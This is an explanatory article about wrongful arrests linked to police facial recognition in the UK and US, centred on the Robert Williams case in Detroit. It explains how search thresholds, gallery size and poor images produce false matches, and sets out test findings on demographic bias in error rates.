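# Wrongful arrests from police facial recognition in the United Kingdom and the United States

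## Police face matching and the arrest of Robert Williams

Police use facial recognition software to identify unknown people. Officers submit a picture of the person, called the probe image, and the software measures how similar the face is to those in a gallery of stored photographs of people whose names are on file. Official policy in both the United Kingdom and the United States treats a suggested name as an investigative lead, which may direct enquiries but does not by itself justify an arrest. Police in both countries have nonetheless arrested innocent people after such a suggestion. One was Robert Williams, a Michigan father of two, who was arrested in January 2020. In Britain, Parliament's science and technology office, POST, links the software to the arrest of an innocent Asian man in January 2026.

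### Three uses

In a retrospective search, an officer tries to identify a face in a still from CCTV, a phone or social media after the event. British forces search the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, mainly custody images (photographs police take after an arrest, called mugshots or booking photos in the US). The software lists the most similar faces, and an operator checks them and passes any match to the investigating officers. Police ran 252,798 such searches in 2024, according to UK Parliament POST.

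Live facial recognition cameras scan passers-by in the street, and software compares each face in real time with a watchlist, a gallery of wanted people that police load for that deployment. When the software finds a possible match, it alerts officers near the camera, who decide whether to stop the person. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, and a national rollout is planned. Police in Scotland and Northern Ireland use only retrospective search.

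In the remaining use, an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name, and a phone app compares the photograph with a list of known people. British police call this operator-initiated facial recognition. South Wales and Gwent Police use it, and London's Metropolitan Police is trialling it.

### From a picture to a name

The software first finds the face in the probe image and turns it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It then compares that template with the template of every photograph in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. Michael King, a biometrics researcher whom Williams's lawyers hired as an expert, describes these steps in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023). Lawyers and police often call the similarity score a "confidence score", which is misleading because it is not the probability that the two pictures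 show the same person. Each developer also uses its own scale, so no single score indicates a match on every system.

The operator sees a candidate list, which ranks the gallery faces most like the probe. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains that the list depends on how many faces the software is set to return and on the threshold, the similarity score below which it reports no match. With a fixed list length and no threshold, the list fills up every time, even if the person in the probe is not in the gallery. A listed face that belongs to someone else is a false match, so most of any long list consists of false matches even when the search has worked.

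The system therefore needs people. A detective with an unidentified suspect requests the search. A reviewer, often in a different unit or agency, compares the probe with the candidates and decides whether to pass one on. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes this check as the normal step before a match becomes a lead. The detective who receives the lead is then supposed to find out whether anything else connects that person to the crime. The arresting officers may be different people again, with little more information than a name and a warrant.

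Britain has one national database for most police face matching, and forces search it with commercial software from companies such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. American systems are more scattered. City departments may license their own, state police may run a larger one, and the FBI runs another that state examiners can query. Each agency chooses how long a list of candidates its searches return, according to a 2019 affidavit published by NACDL (2019), the American association of criminal defence lawyers. Detroit's police had their own system in 2019 but sent the Williams search to the Michigan State Police.

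### The Williams case: the search

The American Civil Liberties Union's case page, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, describes Robert Williams's arrest as the first publicly reported case of police arresting the wrong person on a false facial recognition match. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) lists nine American cases, including his, in which a facial recognition search produced a suspect and a witness then picked that suspect from a set of photographs. Williams's case is unusually well documented because he sued, and the people who handled his match had to testify under oath.

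Two court filings help separate agreed facts from alleged ones. Williams's lawyers gave his account in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The City of Detroit's reply, *Defendants' Answer to Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2023), admits some of the complaint's paragraphs and denies many others as "untrue in the manner and form alleged". This wording rejects a paragraph without giving another version of events.

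Both sides agree that on 2 October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit, and that cameras recorded the theft. The shop's security contractor gave Detroit police five videos and three stills. The stills were poor because the thief wore a baseball cap, stood at an angle to the camera and had shadow across his face. According to Williams's lawyers, a salesperson had talked with the thief face to face for about 25 seconds in good light.

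Five months later, on 8 March 2019, Detective Levan Adams sent a search request to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit, which forwarded it to the state police. Someone could have stopped the process here by refusing the picture. King estimates that the face in the probe image measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him they could manage with about 35 pixels between the eyes if the image was otherwise close to ideal. He argues that an automatic quality check should have rejected the image. Jennifer Coulson, the state police examiner who ran the search, rated it "poor" in her notes, but in the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023) she agreed that she had deemed it suitable.

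Coulson chose one of the three stills, cropped out the other people and compared it with roughly 49 million photographs. These included arrest and prison photographs and current and expired driving licences, so Williams was in the gallery even though he had no criminal convictions. Two algorithms, one from Rank One Computing and one from NEC, searched the gallery. Each always returned either 243 candidates or none, and this time both returned 243. The image was also run through the FBI's system, which returns either 50 candidates or none, and it returned none.

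Williams was ninth on the Rank One list, with a photograph from an expired licence, and was not on the NEC list. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list.

King thinks the examiner should have been suspicious because the FBI search returned no candidates and because Williams's current photograph was missing from the results. The missing photograph seems the stronger warning, since the same algorithm had two good photographs of him and put only the older one among its top 243. NEC's failure to list him is a weaker warning, because King doubts that NEC's software, which dated from about 2011, could have handled such a poor picture with any accuracy.

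### The examiner and her reviewer

Coulson testified that she usually compares about the first 25 candidates when the probe is clear, and up to about 150 when it is worse. She could not recall how many she had compared that day. The similarity score appears directly below each photograph, but she does not look at it "because that's not what I'm looking for". She said she had done "nothing" with the knowledge that Williams was missing from the NEC list. No protocol required her to act on it or to check whether his other photographs matched.

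Coulson did a morphological comparison, inspecting the two faces feature by feature. The state police form lists 13 features. By King's reading, it marks all but five (eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair) as at least partly hidden, and he doubts that such a coarse image could reveal anything distinctive even in those five. Coulson kept correcting the lawyers when they used the word "identification". She said she was looking for a "viable candidate", someone the police should investigate further, and accepted that this could turn out to be the wrong person.

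A second reviewer then had to agree. Coulson emailed the lead report to Angela Yankowski, her supervisor's supervisor, at noon on 11 March, and Yankowski approved it four minutes later. Yankowski had received neither the candidate lists nor the notes on hidden features. Coulson had not checked the age of the licence photograph, so she had not told Yankowski that it was an old one. Yankowski was therefore reviewing only one pair of pictures, which a colleague had already judged alike. Four minutes may be enough to compare two pictures, but the comparison could not have revealed how weak the search behind them had been. The testimony does not establish whether either woman was affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it.

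The report that reached Detroit carried a printed warning that it was "not a positive identification" and "not probable cause to arrest". The City of Detroit admits that the report gave no similarity score or other candidates, and that its police never asked for either. According to King, nobody in the Crime Intelligence Unit compared the two faces before forwarding the report to the detective. Coulson heard nothing back from Detroit.

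### The lineup and the warrant

The case passed to Donald Bussa, who testified in the *Videotaped deposition of Det. Donald Bussa* (2022) that he had become a detective the year he received the case, after a decade spent mostly on patrol. He tried to take the obvious next step of asking someone who had seen the thief. The city admits that a Shinola representative told him in June that the company did not want to force its employees to appear in court, and that a lineup he had planned with one employee never took place.

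He turned instead to Katherine Johnston, who worked for the shop's loss-prevention contractor. On 30 July 2019 detectives showed her a photo lineup with one picture of Williams and five of fillers, people known to be innocent. Johnston had never seen the thief in person. She had watched the same footage the police had, and she chose Williams after comparing the six faces with a still from it.

Johnston had no memory of the thief to test, so her choice only looked like a witness's confirmation. She had repeated the examiner's comparison with less training, and no algorithm had picked the other five photos for their likeness to the probe image. Experiments by Argueta, King and colleagues suggest that a large gallery makes this kind of mistake more likely. Williams's lawyers also allege that a detective told Johnston about the facial recognition match beforehand and that Bussa stood close by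 while she chose. The city denies these allegations.

Bussa's warrant request described the search result as "a hit". According to the ACLU complaint, he wrote it the same day and left out that Johnston was not an eyewitness, that the probe image was dark and blurred, and that the matching photograph came from an expired licence. The city denies this. But the complaint quotes James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, telling the city's police board in July 2020 that the request did not mention that the person who picked out Williams "was not a direct witness".

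A police supervisor, a prosecutor and a magistrate could also have asked questions at this stage. Williams's lawyers allege that the supervisor who signed was a timekeeping sergeant with no investigative experience. They also allege that neither the prosecutor's office nor the magistrate received the video. If so, nobody who approved the warrant could have personally compared the thief with Williams. The magistrate approved the warrant in late August.

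The warrant then went unserved for more than four months. In September, Detroit adopted a policy that limited facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions, which would have ruled out a search over stolen watches. According to the lawyers, the policy did not require anyone to review warrants already issued.

### Arrest and release

On 9 January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Williams in his driveway in the suburb of Farmington Hills, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They took him to the Detroit Detention Center, where he spent the night on a concrete slab. His lawyers say he was driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft, and that nobody had asked him for an alibi.

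The next day he pleaded not guilty by video link. Two investigators then questioned him, mainly about other shop thefts, and showed him an enlarged still from the Shinola footage. Williams held it beside his face and told them it was not him. By his account, the officers saw that he was right. This seems to have been the first time anyone in the investigation had compared the thief's picture with Williams in person. The officers told him they had no authority to release him, and he went back to a cell for about eight more hours. He was released on a personal bond, a promise to return to court, after about 30 hours in custody.

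On 13 January, according to King, the detective on the case also concluded that Williams was not the man in the video. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 23 January, but "without prejudice", which left them free to bring it again.

### Wrongful and unlawful arrest

Williams's arrest was wrongful in the sense that he had not committed the offence. Whether it was lawful depends on the information police had at the time, not on whether he was guilty. American police need probable cause, which is roughly a reasonable belief, based on facts, that the person committed a crime. In England and Wales, an officer needs reasonable grounds for suspicion. A hunch does not meet either standard, but an arrest that meets the relevant standard is lawful even if the person is innocent.

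An arrest made under a warrant is harder to challenge because a magistrate has already found the evidence sufficient. Williams's lawyers therefore argued that Bussa had obtained the warrant by knowingly or recklessly misstating or omitting facts, and that an accurate and complete request would not have shown probable cause.

No court ruled on that argument. According to the complaint, the city's chief lawyer said at the July 2020 board meeting that Detroit "would be conceding liability". Williams sued in April 2021, and the city contested most of his account in its 2023 answer. The two sides settled in June 2024. Detroit agreed to change its rules and to pay $300,000, a figure reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) describes the deal as the compromise of a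 disputed claim, with no admission of liability.

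## How a search returns the wrong person

Nearly all of the 243 photographs on each list in the Williams search must have shown someone other than the thief, although neither algorithm had malfunctioned. The software returns wrong faces because of the way it measures similarity.

### Turning a face into numbers

The software first has to find the face. It typically locates the eyes and uses them to rotate, crop and scale the picture to a standard layout. An error here spoils every later step. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software behind Britain's national search. The testers checked 28 pictures whose first results looked odd, and could mark the eyes by hand. In some pictures the software had failed to find the eyes, and in others it had matched a small face in the background.

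A neural network then turns the face into a template, an ordered list of numbers also called a vector. Early systems used hand-chosen measurements, such as distances between facial landmarks. A modern network learns its own measurements from large numbers of labelled photographs, training until pictures of one person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. A single number in the vector usually doesn't correspond to a feature that a person could name, such as the width of the nose.

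A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them. Argueta and colleagues used it to find look-alikes for their lineup experiments. For vectors a and b, each with n numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the vector a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If each face had two numbers instead of hundreds, for example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Commercial developers may use other formulas or rescale the result.

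The software can compute the gallery's vectors in advance, so for each search it only has to compute the probe's vector before comparing and ranking.

Two vectors can be close even when the faces look nothing alike. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, in the *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025), warns that the national search may return a young black woman with a full head of hair for a picture of an older bald white man. Such results are probably unusual with clear pictures, because most candidates in the National Physical Laboratory's test belonged to the same demographic group as the probe. A reviewer can reject such a candidate at a glance, but will find it harder to catch a false match who resembles the person in the picture.

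### Lists and thresholds

How often a search returns a wrong face depends heavily on whether the system applies a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory measured the difference with photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). It searched for them among about 180,000 photographs, nearly all of them real custody images of other people.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where the gallery also held a photograph of the volunteer. The testers ran another 3,914 searches after removing the volunteer's photograph. With no threshold, all of these would have returned a wrong person. Applying a threshold changed how often each kind of error occurred.

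| Threshold | Right person missed, when in the gallery | Wrong person returned, when the right one was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

A high threshold protects innocent people in the gallery but misses more offenders. When the threshold was lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, fewer than one extra search in 100 found the right person, but the share of false results rose from 2.7% to almost a third.

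The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test does not state the threshold police use, but it reports that their setting finds a person who is in the gallery over 99% of the time, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed for a more permissive setting after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The forces knew that the permissive setting made more errors with women and ethnic minorities, but argued that the risk was small because people would make the final decision.

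How much a threshold matters depends on how often the offender is in the gallery, which police rarely know. In an invented example, police run 2,000 searches on a system that always returns a list. The offender is in the gallery in half of the searches and ranks first in 90% of those. The top face is then right in 900 searches (45%) and wrong in 1,100, including 1,000 in which the offender was not in the gallery.

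With a threshold that lets through every right top face but only 5% of the wrong ones, the police receive 900 right faces and 55 wrong ones, so a face they receive is right about 94% of the time. This example is generous, since a real threshold also blocks some right faces. The result also depends heavily on how many offenders are in the gallery. If only one in ten is, the same software and threshold return 180 right faces and 91 wrong ones, and a returned face is right only 66% of the time.

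A reviewer may choose a suspect from further down the list, as happened with Williams, who was ninth. In *The rise of facial recognition policing*, the journalist Mark Wilding (2026) describes a black man whom South Wales Police wrongly arrested over stalking offences after he appeared 32nd on a list. The force apologised and paid him damages in November 2025.

### Why larger galleries give closer look-alikes

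The tallest person in a random crowd of 10,000 will usually be taller than the tallest in a crowd of 100. Similarly, the highest-scoring wrong face in a search, which is the most dangerous one, will usually score higher when the database contains more people. Each new person added is another chance of a high score, while the offender's own score against the probe image stays the same.

In experiments that Argueta and colleagues review, the scores between different people's pictures rose as researchers enrolled more people, while the scores between pictures of the same person hardly changed. In galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the gallery's size, so each tenfold increase in size lowered it by about the same amount. The number of people in the gallery from the same demographic group as the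 person in the probe matters most, so adding women has little effect on the accuracy of a search for a man.

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of the scale. If a gallery holds N photographs and each comparison has a probability f of producing a false match, a search will produce N × f false matches on average. For illustration, take 19 million photographs and a false match rate of one in a million:

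19,000,000 × 0.000001 = 19

A seemingly negligible error rate thus produces 19 false matches per search. These may show fewer than 19 people, because police often hold several photographs of the same person.

Results from a small test gallery do not carry over to a national one. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the gallery returned someone at a threshold of 0.80. Britain's searchable gallery is nearly 90 times larger. If every comparison carried the same independent risk, about 91% of such searches would return someone. That figure is probably too high, because false matches cluster on certain faces, but the true rate could still be many times 2.7%.

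A larger gallery is also more likely to contain the offender, so police have a reason to want more photographs. British forces have searched the passport database, which UK Parliament POST says covers more than 45 million people. Whether the extra photographs make the top result more reliable depends on how many offenders they add for each additional innocent person.

### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance

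A "93% match" shown to an officer may be a cosine similarity of 0.93, or a score that the developer has converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Neither figure depends on how many other photographs the software searched, or on whether the offender was likely to be among them.

The volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's test included a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but their pictures scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person typically do. A high score can therefore accurately measure the likeness between two different people.

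Turning a score into a probability takes further information, which Bayes' rule combines:

odds after the search = odds before the search × (how often same-person pairs score this high ÷ how often different-person pairs do)

If exactly one of the 19 million photographs in the earlier illustration shows the offender, the odds that any particular photograph does are about 1 to 19 million before the search. If same-person pairs always pass the threshold and different-person pairs pass it once in a million comparisons, passing multiplies those odds by a million, to 1 to 19. About 20 photographs would pass and one of them would show the offender, so each has a 5% chance on average of being the right one.

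With a clear probe, the offender's photograph will probably rank first among the 20, so the top face is more likely than the others to be the offender's. But if the gallery has no photograph of the offender, everyone on the list is innocent, however high their scores.

### Good photographs and bad ones

Current facial recognition software makes very few errors on good photographs. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial algorithms at thresholds that allowed about one false match per million comparisons. Each algorithm still missed no more than 1% of true matches. The researchers used photographs good enough for an identity document, taken with the subjects' consent.

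Police can learn little from such figures about a search that uses a CCTV still. The figures measure errors per comparison, and a police search makes millions of comparisons. Most of the test pictures are also far better than any an investigator is likely to have. Even the selfies in the National Physical Laboratory's test had about 200 pixels between the eyes, roughly ten times as many as the probe in the Williams case. The testers also retook many other pictures that came out blurred.

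Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, which removes the fine differences between similar faces and leaves the coarse layout that many people share. An angled view hides part of the face and changes the proportions of the rest. A ceiling camera, for example, makes the forehead look larger and the chin smaller than in the custody image used for comparison, which was taken from straight ahead.

Officers sometimes make a poor picture worse by using a phone to photograph CCTV footage on a screen. If the phone is tilted, the face comes out stretched. The screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera sensor's and produce wavy bands across the face, and reflections may cover part of it. The phone then compresses a picture that the CCTV system has already compressed. Enlarging the result adds pixels but no information about the face.

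Poor image quality tends to lower the offender's score. A system with a threshold then usually misses the match, while one that always returns a list ranks the offender lower and puts a stranger at the top. Poor quality can also change other people's scores, so a threshold that suits sharp photographs may not suit blurred ones. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold for the kind of picture they are using.

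Refusing bad probes would prevent some of these errors, but British police do not always refuse them. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) says that HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported in November 2026 that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces in them. Staffordshire Police told Wilding that it had searched with composites, the modern version of a police sketch. One of the academics who developed the composite system told him that recognition rates were "very poor".

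### The Police National Database

The government created the Police National Database, now Britain's main gallery, so that police forces could share intelligence, as an inquiry had recommended after the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002. It opened in 2011. The Home Office dates the database's face search to 2013, but Wilding reports that Alastair MacGregor, then biometrics commissioner, learned in spring 2014 that the search had gone live five days earlier, with 12 million custody images already uploaded.

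Police ran 3,360 face searches in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021. The Home Office then upgraded the algorithm, and the number rose to 85,000 in 2022. It reached 291,341 in the year to March 2026, and 74% of those searches returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software.

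Few of these possible matches may turn into leads. In 2023–24 Police Scotland searched the database with 3,813 probe images and recorded 57 positive matches or leads, about 1.5%. The 1.5% comes from an earlier year than the 74% and measures a later stage, so the gap between them is not an error rate. Many offenders may have had no photograph in the gallery.

The database holds about 19 million custody images, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner says 16 million of them are in the searchable gallery. Nobody knows how many different people the images show. A search returns up to 50 results. The software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, came out in 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec has updated it several times since, and that tests by the US standards agency NIST showed improvements. The Home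 Office has chosen an Idemia algorithm for its new matching service, and the National Physical Laboratory (2025) has also tested that algorithm. In December 2025, the Home Office planned to start operational trials of a new algorithm in early 2026.

Many people in the gallery have never been charged with anything. Police take custody images before anyone has decided whether to prosecute, and then upload them. In 2012 the High Court in England ruled that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had released without charge. The face search went live after that ruling, when many such photographs were still on file.

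The images remain partly because the database cannot delete them in bulk, according to the Home Office. Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner, told a parliamentary committee about this explanation in 2023, Computer Weekly reported. Deleting the images one by one is slow and expensive, and a minister told a UK Parliament inquiry that forces would have to make cuts elsewhere to pay for it.

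A Home Office review in 2017 advised forces to check their images regularly and delete those they should not keep. Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they’re cleared* reports that 11 of the 17 forces the commissioner inspected over two years did not routinely review and delete images unless the people in them asked. People who do not know that police have kept their photograph are unlikely to ask.

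Computer Weekly reports estimates of the number of unlawfully held images ranging from the Scottish commissioner's "hundreds of thousands" to Sampson's "probably several million". Police Scotland removes the photographs of people who are not convicted, unless they have earlier convictions, but its officers can still search such photographs kept by English and Welsh forces. Police chiefs and the Home Office began a national programme on retention in October 2023. Three years later, inspectors were still finding custody images that forces should have deleted.

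A retrospective search can return only people whose photographs are in the gallery, so deleting an innocent person's photograph removes the risk that a search will wrongly return them. Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, says that police photographed him in 2021 after he was attacked on a night out and they mistook him for a suspect. They released him without charge but kept the picture. In January 2026 officers arrested him for a burglary in Milton Keynes, where he had never been, after a search returned that photograph.

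## Why false matches fall more heavily on some groups

Some people in the gallery are more likely to be falsely matched than others. In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Police National Database's facial recognition software. At one setting, the software returned a wrong person in 5.5% of searches for black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers.

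### What the percentages count

These figures come from searches at a threshold of 0.80 for volunteers who had no photograph in the gallery, so any face returned was someone else's. About 55 in every 1,000 searches for black volunteers returned at least one face. This 5.5% is the share of searches that produced a false match, not the share of black people whom the software misidentifies or the share of returned faces that are wrong. It is also based on the group of the person in the probe image, whereas a false match harms the person in the gallery, who usually belongs to the same group.

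The National Physical Laboratory built a balanced gallery with about 30,000 photographs each of Asian, black and white women and men. "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background. Every group had the same number of photographs, so unequal arrest rates cannot explain the differences.

| Person in the probe | Wrong person returned at 0.80 | At 0.75 | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
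| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At 0.80, nearly all the false results for black volunteers came from searches for women, so the 5.5% figure overstates the rate for black men, who figure in many of the known wrongful arrests. The rate for black men was close to that for white men at 0.80 and about three times as high at 0.70. The rate at 0.80 was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

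The standard error of the 0.04% figure for white volunteers is as large as the figure itself, which may come from a single false result. Saying the software is "137 times worse" for black faces would therefore be far too precise, but the difference is much too large to attribute to chance.

### How one threshold gives unequal error rates

The software applies the same threshold to everyone, but the scores it gives to pairs of different people tend to be higher in some groups. Suppose the highest score in searches for people who are not in the gallery averages 0.65 for one group and 0.70 for another, and that in both groups these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.05.

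A threshold of 0.80 is three standard deviations above the first group's average, so about 0.13% of its searches return a false match. The same threshold is only two standard deviations above the second group's average, so about 2.3% of its searches do. A small difference in average scores produces 17 times as many false matches because the threshold lies in the thin tail of each curve.

At a threshold of 0.70 the rates are 16% and 50%. The second group's rate is now only about three times the first's, but the gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 34. The laboratory's results follow the same pattern. At 0.70 the software returned a wrong person in 51.0% of searches for black volunteers and 11.6% of searches for white volunteers. The ratio was much smaller than at 0.80, but the gap was much larger. A stricter threshold can therefore increase the ratio between groups while reducing false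 matches in every group.

The laboratory did not investigate why the scores differ. A common explanation is that a network trained on few pictures of black women learns less about how their faces differ from one another.

Scores for two pictures of the same person also vary by group. At a setting of 0.90, no search returned a wrong person, but the software missed 13% of the black volunteers in the gallery, 9% of the white volunteers and 2% of the Asian volunteers. Police using that setting would therefore fail to find offenders from some groups more often than others.

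### The dispute over a higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, responded by ordering a higher match threshold, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

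The fall to 14% does not measure how many useful leads the forces lost, because some of the missing results would have been false matches. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of the correct matches. The forces probably lost more, because blurred stills lower the offender's score. But most possible matches may never have become leads anyway, since Police Scotland recorded leads from only about 1.5% of its probe images in 2023–24.

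The council could use old records to estimate how many correct matches would be lost by raising the threshold to protect innocent people. It could take past matches that other evidence later confirmed and count how many scored above the higher threshold. The 56% and 14% figures do not measure this loss.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. In the year to March 2026, 74% of searches produced a possible match, so police have probably not returned to the stricter threshold.

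Few people outside policing and government could challenge the reversal at the time. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, Home Office ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of it only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

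The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the database's face searches by November 2025, two months before officers arrested Alvi Choudhury. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because a force would have to notice a mistake and trace it to the search before reporting it.

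### The replacement software

The National Physical Laboratory ran the same pictures through the planned replacement, Idemia's algorithm. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the right person ranked first in all 3,513 searches where the gallery held their photograph. The lowest score for a right match was 3,981, and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gave no false matches and no missed matches, so there was no difference between groups.

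Group differences reappeared when the testers moved the threshold outside that range, though they were smaller than those in Cognitec's software. At a setting that returned a wrong person in 2% of all searches, the rate was 2.4% for black volunteers and 1.5% for white volunteers. At a much stricter setting, the software missed about 10% of black women and 5% of black men who were in the gallery.

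The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a new retrospective algorithm, presumably Idemia's, as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test supports this claim for clear photographs, a gallery of about 180,000 and a suitable threshold. In police use, a gallery of millions will raise the highest scores for wrong matches, and poor stills will lower the scores for correct ones. The gap between wrong and correct scores in the test, from 3,051 to 3,981, may then disappear, and the police would again have to choose between missing offenders and returning innocent people as matches.

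The new algorithm was not in general use by late 2026. The Home Office said in November that forces could roll it out "from next year". According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors reported the same month that the algorithm police were using was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

*Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, an earlier test of the NEC software used by the Metropolitan and South Wales forces, reports no demographic variation in its retrospective searches. This result also bears on whether such differences are inevitable, but it means little without knowing the setting, because even Cognitec's software found nearly everyone in every group when it applied no threshold and the right person was in the gallery.

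### What happens with poor pictures

Both laboratory tests used good photographs. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) tested worse images in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*. They used synthetic faces so that they could make the same face blurrier or turn it away from the camera in controlled steps. They generated 50,000 faces and used software to label each by sex and as black, white or Asian. They then drew a gallery of 167 faces that roughly matched the US population and searched it with 167 probe images, half of which showed someone who was not in the gallery. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution one at a time, and repeated the experiment 256 times with ArcFace, an openly available algorithm.

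False matches were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality. Blur and low resolution mainly made the software miss people who were in the gallery, and the highest rate of missed matches was about 20 times the highest rate of false matches. Degraded pictures probably produced fewer false matches because the threshold was fixed and these pictures score lower against everyone, so fewer strangers pass. A system without a threshold would not protect innocent people in this way.

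Cuellar and colleagues found that black people, especially black women, had higher rates of false matches under many of the conditions tested, and white men often had the lowest. As the pictures got worse, these differences shrank but the differences in missed matches grew, with Asian and black women having the highest rates of missed matches.

The pattern for black women agrees with the laboratory's results, but the experiment is weaker evidence about police searches. A gallery of 167 faces has few close look-alikes. Only about 5% of the generated faces were black, and the generator may have learned to produce less varied black faces than white ones, which would make them easier to confuse for reasons unrelated to real people.

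Cuellar and colleagues also argue that, even for the worst-affected groups, facial recognition is more accurate than many older forensic methods. As examples, they give false positive rates of 0.0001% for facial recognition on good pictures and 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. But the facial recognition figure is for a single comparison, not a whole search.

### Findings from NIST

The American standards agency NIST tests software from many developers. Biometric Update reports that the agency began measuring demographic differences after Joy Buolamwini's *Gender Shades* study. That study had found large differences in how well commercial software could tell a person's sex from a photograph.

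Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between demographic groups persisted in NIST's September 2026 results even as different developers took the lead. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, gives an extreme example in which the top-performing system in March 2025 produced 358 false positives among West African women over 65 for each one among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Such a ratio can be very large when the lower rate is close to zero, so it does not show how high the risk is for either group.

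NIST's September results cover one-to-one comparison, in which software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. A higher false match rate per comparison usually means more false matches in a police search, but how many more also depends on the similarity score required for a match and on whose photographs are in the database.

### Who is in the gallery

Even software with equal error rates for every group would put one group at greater risk if police held more photographs of its members per head. In the arrest figures the National Physical Laboratory used, black people account for about 10% of arrests among the three ethnic groups, but only 4% of the population of England and Wales. If the number of custody images is proportional to arrests, police hold more than twice as many photographs per head of black people as of the whole population.

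The share of false matches that falls on each group also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 with its balanced gallery, as if the probes had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people arrested. White men would then make up about 69% of the probes but 29% of the wrong faces ranked first. Asian men would make up 7% of the probes and 27% of those faces, and black men 9% and 16%. The laboratory notes that the mix of probes can affect these shares more than the software's bias does.

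Some of the gaps found in the test may also be smaller in the real gallery. If the database's roughly 19 million custody images have the same racial breakdown as arrests, nearly 16 million show white people and about 1.8 million show black people, compared with 60,000 of each in the test. A search for a white suspect would therefore include far more potential look-alikes than in the test, and the false match rate could rise faster for white probes than for black ones. But an innocent black person would still be more likely than an innocent white person to be in the gallery. Only a test on the real gallery could show how these effects balance.

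### Whether human review removes the bias

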